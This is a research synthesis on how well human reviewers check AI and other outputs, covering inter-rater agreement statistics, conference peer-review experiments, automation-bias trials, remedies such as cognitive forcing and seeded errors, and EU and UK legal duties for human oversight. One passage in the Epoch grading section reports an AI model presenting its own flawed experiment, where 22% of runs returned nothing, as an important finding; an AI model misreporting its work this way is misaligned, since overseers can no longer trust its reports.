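Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two officials review the same 100 outputs, each approves 90, and they agree on 84. Two people who approved 90% of outputs at random would both approve 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, adjusts for this:

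κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, both officials approve 82 outputs, but of the ten that one official rejects, the other rejects only two.

Accurate reviewers can still have a low kappa. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 5% of correct ones, with independent errors. If half the outputs are wrong, their kappa is about 0.72. If only 3% are wrong, it drops to about 0.30, because most of their rejections are now false overrides, and the two reviewers usually make these on different files. Kappas from two offices are therefore hard to compare unless their systems are wrong about equally often.

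### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a large conference on machine learning, has twice tested its own reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, return to an experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference, when they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated it with 882 papers and didn't tell the committees, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The published counts give these kappas:

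| Decision | Agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 (166 papers) | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Accept or reject, 2021 (882 papers) | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
| Flag for ethics review, 2021 | 96% | 95% | 0.11 |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 result slightly overstates agreement because it treats the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, kappa is about 0.31.

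Flagging ethics problems is closer to most review of machine output, because both involve looking for rare problems. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they had only three in common. If every flag was justified and the committees noticed problems independently, each caught only about 13% of the problems. The counts would also fit if many of the flags were unnecessary.

Some split decisions were close calls rather than mistakes. The people running each committee could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if those decisions count as agreement, disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and her co-chairs also showed some of these people the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right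 in only 7%. But in some cases one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's overall generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, the shared and personal parts had almost the same variance (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from personal opinion.

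Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel out much of the disagreement between individuals. With three independent reviewers on each committee, the two committees' average scores should correlate at about 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Extra reviewers therefore seem to help less than expected, perhaps because people on the same committee influence one another.

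Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having many references would be consistent but wrong. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts and found no correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers all scored fairly high, which makes any correlation among them harder to see. Still, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

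Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers scored a research idea from 0 to 10 without knowing they would see it again, then rescored it, typically about three weeks later. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone repeats their first score exactly, was only 0.59. Zhang, Wang and Chen estimate that one person's score would have to move by more than 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise.

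### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They recruited ten safety researchers as judges to provide answers for comparison. Each of 135 AI-written proposals received scores from 1 to 5 from four judges, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig, Joren and Benton compared each judge's preferences with those of the two judges from the other pair.

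The judges' first scores agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time (a kappa of about 0.06), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a judge held with strong confidence after the discussion, which were less than a fifth of the total.

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident judge had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts would agree with the judge's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% covers only clear cases, so it does not measure how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. The model's score is also uncertain. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about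 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, and the real margin is wider because these pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

The recorded discussions give some idea of why the judges disagreed. An AI model sorted the reasons:

- In 17% of cases, one judge had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.
- In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations.
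- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

More time might have prevented some of the misreadings. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where *TASTE* also appeared, worked out that the judges had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. But more time wouldn't settle a disagreement about whether novelty matters more than practicality.

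### Grading against an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research institute, grades AI models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, using the criteria it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best two of six models met 65% of the criteria on average in October 2026. They stressed that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

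Expert graders can notice faults that a simple checklist would miss. In one of the October tasks, a model ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. A grader who only checked whether the report stated a clear finding would have passed the report.

When an output must meet every criterion to pass, small grading errors can change the result. Suppose an output meets all 20 criteria on a list, and each of two graders wrongly fails any given criterion 2% of the time. They agree on about 96% of the individual criteria, but each gives the output a full score only about 67% of the time, and they agree on whether it passes only about 56% of the time. An organisation should therefore measure agreement on the final decision as well as on the separate criteria.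 The October summary reports neither figure.

Another approach is to give graders an example of acceptable work. For the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, evaluators compare each AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators judged Fable 5's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. This gives every grader the same reference point, though a mediocre professional's work would be easy to match.

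### Judges who know the AI's answer

Graders often know what the machine concluded before they assess it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can check an AI when they already know its answer, as part of research on how people might oversee systems more capable than they are. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of them, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

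In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussed them with the AI, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Given their overall accuracy, they must also have rejected about 100 of the AI's 576 correct answers, so they introduced more errors than they removed.

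The 37.5% figure overstates how well people caught the AI's errors. In 20 of the 72 catches, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. People caught the AI contradicting itself, or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, in only 40 cases, about 21% of the AI's errors.

Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than the others', but they did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned to analyze those questions separately, so that difference needs to be replicated.

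In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. Each of 106 British freelancers saw the AI's answers to 48 questions and had about 20 minutes to research each one online. Half also got a list from the AI of things to look up. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have taken each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

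Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right on average. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the AI's answers but not the list. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had AI, and two did worse than almost all of them. Ten people is a small group, but the AI seems to have made people more alike without making them more accurate. If so, two graders who consulted the same AI would have a higher kappa without being more accurate.

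The experiments show how hard it is to check an AI outside one's own field, because the participants were not lawyers or surgeons. The experiments also used AI models from 2023. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study and concluded that its participants probably did well because they could answer some questions that the AI couldn't. As AI models answer more questions correctly, fewer reviewers will have that advantage.

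### What expert grading needs

Reviewers need a written standard, or they may be answering different questions. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately, and that the committee decide how to combine the scores, so that reviewers don't each choose their own weights. A standard alone isn't enough, since the judges in TASTE had one and their first scores still barely agreed.

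Graders should not know whether a person or a machine produced the work, and they should judge the case before they see the machine's answer or each other's. Otherwise they may be swayed, like the analysts whose coding agent favoured one side. The source is harder to hide when AI-written text has a recognisable style.

At least two people should grade each case, with a third to adjudicate. If each grader is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, two graders will disagree on 32% of cases with two possible answers. Sending only those cases to an equally good third grader raises accuracy to about 90%. The first two graders will agree on the wrong answer in another 4% of cases, which the adjudicator never sees. That share grows if the graders tend to make the same mistakes, so the adjudicator should also review some of the cases on which they agree.

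Anyone who publishes grades should also report how often the graders agreed before any discussion, along with chance agreement or kappa and the share of cases left out. TASTE is a good example because it reports both the 77% and the 53% that preceded it.

### When there is no correct answer

Grading works differently when careful experts can reasonably disagree. In such cases, an organisation can sometimes create a correct answer by adopting a rule, for example that a missing signature is never enough to refuse a claim. Graders can then check whether a decision followed the rule, but their agreement doesn't show that the rule is fair; Dutch officials, for instance, could apply theirs correctly and still ruin families.

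When no rule settles which answer is correct, forcing a single label on each case hides disagreement among the experts. If six out of ten experts prefer one of two proposals, recording the six-to-four split is more accurate than recording that proposal as better.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If committees will make some mistakes anyway, it may be better if they make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. The same could apply to benefit claims or job applications. Training every official to refuse the same borderline claims would raise their measured agreement (kappa), but it could also turn scattered errors into a consistent bias against one group of claimants.

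Later results can sometimes show which expert was right. A funder could support both proposals in each of the 92 pairs and compare the results, but the judges who disagreed about which proposal was more important might well disagree about the results too.

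## Trials of changes to the review process

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many errors can change the point at which reviewers see the machine's answer, the information shown with it, what reviewers are held accountable for, or which cases they get. Researchers have tested all four changes, mostly by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same task.

When reviewers become more sceptical, they tend to catch more of the machine's errors but also override more of its correct outputs, so the most useful trials report how reviewers did overall as well as when the machine was wrong.

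### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known trial supporting cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The simple designs showed its suggestion and an explanation straight away. The three forcing designs made people answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers call all three cognitive forcing, although only the first makes people commit to an answer beforehand.

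| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance but didn't significantly change overall accuracy. Out of 100 questions, the AI was wrong on 25, and forcing gave people about five more correct answers on those. Since they gained only about one correct answer overall, they must have lost about four on the 75 questions where the AI was right. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would do more harm than good, gaining about one correct answer in 100 and losing almost five.

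People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that lets its staff choose the interface may lose the benefit. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so it is unclear whether committing to an answer helps more than a short delay.

The most direct evidence against forcing comes from medicine. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation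 and could change their answer.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% in the first to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. The catch rate was 65% for people who saw the AI's recommendation first and 52% for those who had to answer before seeing it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

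That gap is weak evidence that forcing does harm, though the trial is better evidence that forcing failed to help. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but individual scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 27 points against forcing to 2 points in its favour.

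In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down. They acknowledge they can't tell how much this mismatch contributed to the result. But the forced group's first answers, based on the same mismatched material, did not become significantly less accurate. The recommendations seem to have led some of that group to abandon correct answers.

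Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5% reported the decline.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence fell sooner than their trust. This would have been fairly reasonable at first. For example, a doctor who is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time should expect it to be right in about 89% of their disagreements, if their errors are independent. Forcing her to form her own answer doesn't give her a reason to prefer it to the AI's.

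The doctor could still notice that she was disagreeing with the AI too often. At these rates, she would disagree on about three recordings in ten when the AI is 90% accurate, and on seven or eight in ten when it is always wrong. Such a change is hard to notice while concentrating on individual patients, but a hospital could see it quickly by pooling all its doctors' first answers. The trial didn't test this use of first answers, but this may be a better reason to collect them than any effect on the doctor.

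The order made little difference in a trial with a working AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The program produced a critique of each diagnosis and a summary of where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
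| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher. But this AI was better than the physicians, so those who saw it first may have scored higher because they followed it more. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

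The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the program to ignore those answers when making its own assessment. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the chat, and 3% of the time when they were not. Someone who wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore leave their own opinion out of the prompt.

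In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Everyone answered each case twice, once with an AI's advice and once without. Whether the advice came with the first or second answer had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final answers in either group.

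The researchers nevertheless recommend that people answer first, because more participants deferred completely to the AI when they saw its output first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study, describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer", which seems too confident. The measure counts people as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, and each person saw only two or three such cases. Some people would have missed them all without any AI. In addition, the increase among the public was not statistically significant.

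### Explanations that are easy to check

Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that an AI's explanations did more to make wrong answers persuasive than to reveal that they were wrong. They asked people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task, and the AI was roughly as accurate as they were.

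On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were 89% accurate, and accuracy was 88% when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. No type of explanation, including those written by a person, was significantly better than showing only the answer and confidence in any of the tasks.

Explanations of the AI's preferred answer tended to help people when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy on the beer reviews and the law school questions when it was wrong. The researchers also tried explanations that argued for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases but didn't become significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

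Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a better result with mazes. People had to pick the real exit out of four, helped by an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI had chosen, while others saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not measurably in the smaller ones. A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help even in the largest mazes, because people had to trace the route themselves. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

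Both sets of results would be consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. A route drawn through a maze lets someone check the answer without solving the maze again, but someone shown a highlighted adjective in a beer review still has to read the review. Similarly, a benefits official learns little from "high risk because the income details are inconsistent", whereas a link to the two conflicting payslips would let her check the claim in seconds.

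The mazes were a favourable case because the explanation for every wrong answer was visibly wrong too. A real system may give a plausible explanation that hides its mistake, or one that the reviewer can't interpret. This may be why highlighted X-rays helped the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment so little.

Fluent explanations carry a particular risk. In the study by Xu and colleagues, members of the public judged whether moles were melanomas, with one of four kinds of help from an AI that was right on ten of twelve images. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

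| What people saw with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with showing the confidence alone, adding the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people always reacted this way, the explanation would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would then choose the written explanation, even though it made people worse at catching errors.

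Columbia DBMI reports that the physicians' accuracy "held steady" when the AI was wrong, and attributes this to their expertise. This is weak evidence that experience protects doctors, because bad advice couldn't have lowered the physicians' accuracy by much. They had a much harder task, naming the disease from a photograph, and were right only 11.5% of the time without AI.

Explanations can still help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with its explanations as well. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The average doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its correct answers.

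### Warnings about particular answers

Reviewers who are warned only that a machine is sometimes wrong still don't know which outputs to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. In the researchers' earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a course on AI had not protected doctors from wrong advice. The new trial randomly assigned 72 physicians, also trained in AI, to diagnose six written cases with or without warnings. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

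The warning showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. In the earlier trial, a similar set of errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points on average, so the warnings may have prevented roughly half of that drop. This comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants and used different versions of ChatGPT.

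A warning of this kind reduces the cost of checking by directing reviewers to the files most likely to be wrong. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and the signal flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 100 outputs, it flags about 13 or 14, of which four are wrong. If, as before, a check costs £8, finds 60% of errors and saves £500 for each error found, checking a flagged output saves about £89 on average. Checking an unflagged output saves about £3.50, which no longer covers the £8 cost.

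One wrong output in 100 would still get through without a flag, and a reviewer might trust an output with a green light more than one with no light at all. The signal may also work less well in practice than it did in the trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the other models would probably not have made the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make it too and rate the answer highly.

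The interval is also wide, so the benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder lists 50 participants, not 72. If the researchers decided to add people after seeing early results, the *p*-value of 0.016 would overstate the evidence.

An organisation with a reliable signal of this kind could also use it to stop showing flagged outputs to the first reviewer, or to send them to a second one.

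### Making people answer for their accuracy

Linda Skitka and her co-authors used the flight simulator again in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They held some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of omission and commission than students held accountable for neither.

Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found that people solving mazes followed fewer of the system's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer than when they earned one cent. But in Kupfer's experiment, merely reminding people of their responsibility made no significant difference to how they chose job candidates.

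The students in the simulator could also meet the demand by checking their gauges more carefully, but Cigna's doctors had almost nothing to check.

How people review also depends on what they have to answer for. Cigna's monthly scorecards gave its doctors a reason to clear claims quickly but no reason to read them. If an employer counts only missed errors, reviewers can protect themselves by overriding more outputs, including correct ones. A fair scheme would count both missed errors and wrong overrides, which requires some cases where the employer already knows the answer.

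### Planting known errors

Airports have tested their security staff with planted errors for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. A typical system works as follows:

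1. The software picks between 1% and 4% of bags and projects a threat onto each.
2. The security officer, called a screener, presses a button if she suspects a threat.
3. The software immediately tells her whether it had projected one. It also tells her if she missed one, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data Forassessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe.
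4. If she found a projected threat, she examines the bag again without it.
5. The software records her hits and misses. In the European Union, a screener whose score falls below a threshold must have extra training.

The last step makes sense only if the score reflects real ability. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' detection of these threats with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats were more likely to find the real items. An earlier study found this link in one dataset but not in another.

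The score needs many planted threats to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues found that it reached 0.7 after about 100 threats. They advise at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. By the standard formula for test length, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 threats and reaching 0.9 about 390.

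An office would need much longer to collect that many. If 3% of files contain a planted error, a benefits official who reads twenty files a day would take about eight months to see 100 such errors. Ten officials would together see 100 in under four weeks, so an office can measure its whole team long before it can fairly judge one person.

The planted errors also have to look real and be hard enough to find. When nearly everyone finds nearly all of them, the scores can't separate good screeners from poor ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat looked artificial, for example because it lay at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. Screeners found these badly aligned threats more easily. The researchers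 estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so they made the screeners' performance look only slightly better.

Whether planted threats make screeners better at their job is less certain. Airports hope they do, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and planting threats raises the number a screener sees from almost none to perhaps three in every 100 bags. It also gives screeners feedback they would rarely get otherwise. But the airport study had no comparison group without planted threats, so it shows only that the threats measure performance.

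This kind of projection measures only the catch rate, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Screeners also search the images themselves instead of reviewing a machine's answer, but the method should still work in other offices because a planted error tests whether a person notices a problem, whatever its source. An office would have to make sure that no planted refusal reached a real claimant.

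### Using the machine to decide who reads what

These remedies are all meant to improve how a person reviews each output. An organisation can instead use the machine to decide how much human attention each case gets. Researchers in Sweden have tested this in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

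Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*:

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 12% fewer (not statistically significant) | |
| False alarms | No more than without AI | |

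The process also reduced the work of reading scans by 44% in the trial's interim results, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a medical news site. If one scan in ten gets a second reader, 100 scans take 110 readings instead of 200, a similar reduction of 45%.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit to patients. In a comparison group with 100 cancers, about 74 would be found at screening and 26 between screenings. The published percentages imply about 95 and 23 in an AI group of the same size, or about 21 more cancers found at screening but only three fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to find out.

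The trial compared two complete processes, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the marks or the choice of who got a second reader. It also didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. False all-clears made radiologists miss more cancers in the eye-tracking experiment, and this may have happened here too. If it did, the benefits outweighed it.

A person still checked each mammogram with a low score, whereas nobody checked a British benefit request with a low fraud score. If a mammogram's score was mistakenly low, one person read it instead of two.

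This trial is the best evidence for any of the remedies because it involved real patients, cancers at their normal rate, and outcomes that did not depend only on the radiologists' own decisions. Its results may not apply where the machine is less accurate, or where only one reader already reviews each case and there is no second reading to save.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Best evidence | Cost | Remaining doubt |
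|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the machine's answer | Less over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues; no benefit in Schlicker and colleagues | More effort on every case, and people like it less | Whether it helps professionals, and whether lost correct answers cancel the gain |
| Explanations | Less over-reliance on hard mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues; no gain over a confidence figure in Bansal and colleagues | Building explanations that people can test quickly | Whether real systems can produce them, since fluent ones can mislead |
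| Warnings on particular outputs | 7.6 points higher in Qazi and colleagues | Several other models must rate every output | Errors that all the models share |
| Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors among students in Skitka's simulator | Measuring accuracy fairly | Defensive overrides, and no use to people without evidence to check |
| Seeded errors | Scores predicted covert test results in Buser and colleagues | About 100 realistic errors for a rough score | Whether they improve performance as well as measure it |
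| Machine decides who gets a second reader | More cancers found with less reading in Gommers and colleagues | Software, and only one reader for most scans | Whether the extra cancers mattered, and whether it works with weaker machines |

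## What laws and official guidance demand of a human reviewer

Few laws require any of these remedies by name. Most require a person to take part in the decision, but they differ on how much the reviewer must do and what happens if the reviewer does too little.

| Law | What the person must do | If she does too little |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Have a real part in the decision | The decision counts as automated, which is allowed only in exceptional cases |
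| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Be "meaningfully" involved | The decision counts as automated, which is usually allowed with safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Understand the system, stay aware of automation bias and be able to override the output | The system's maker or user may be breaking the law |
| California's privacy regulations | Understand the output, review it with other information and have authority to change the decision | The person affected gets notices and often a right to opt out or appeal |
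| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Review substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise | The person affected gets an explanation and can ask for human review |

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Since 2018 the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them, such as a loan refusal. Organisations can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, another law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

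Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators wrote in their 2018 guidelines that human oversight takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a "token gesture" and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one click by an employee would be enough.

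The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked Schufa to explain its score. Schufa replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Schufa could avoid the duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how Schufa had calculated it.

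Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a decision can count as automated even if an employee had real power to decide otherwise, because the test is whether the score was decisive.

It is hard to determine from a log how much automated scores influenced a reviewer's decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its records would look the same whether the scores changed very little or decided most of the cases. The scores changed very little if loan officers who had never seen them would have refused 95 of the same applicants, but they decided most of the cases if those officers would have refused only 40.

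### Meaningful involvement in the UK

In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

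The bigger change is that organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

A benefits official is presumably involved in a meaningful way if they read the bank statements and can approve the payment, but not if they only release a refusal letter drafted by software. Even an official who reads the whole file can be swayed by an automated score, so meaningful involvement doesn't guarantee an independent judgement.

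### A duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that make them, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
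- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

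According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 of the EU AI Act appears to be the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias (automation bias). They doubt it will do much in its present form. One problem is that it puts the duty on the provider, who controls the design and the instructions but not the reviewer's workload, training or targets. They argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 requires them to supply competent, trained staff, although it doesn't mention automation bias.

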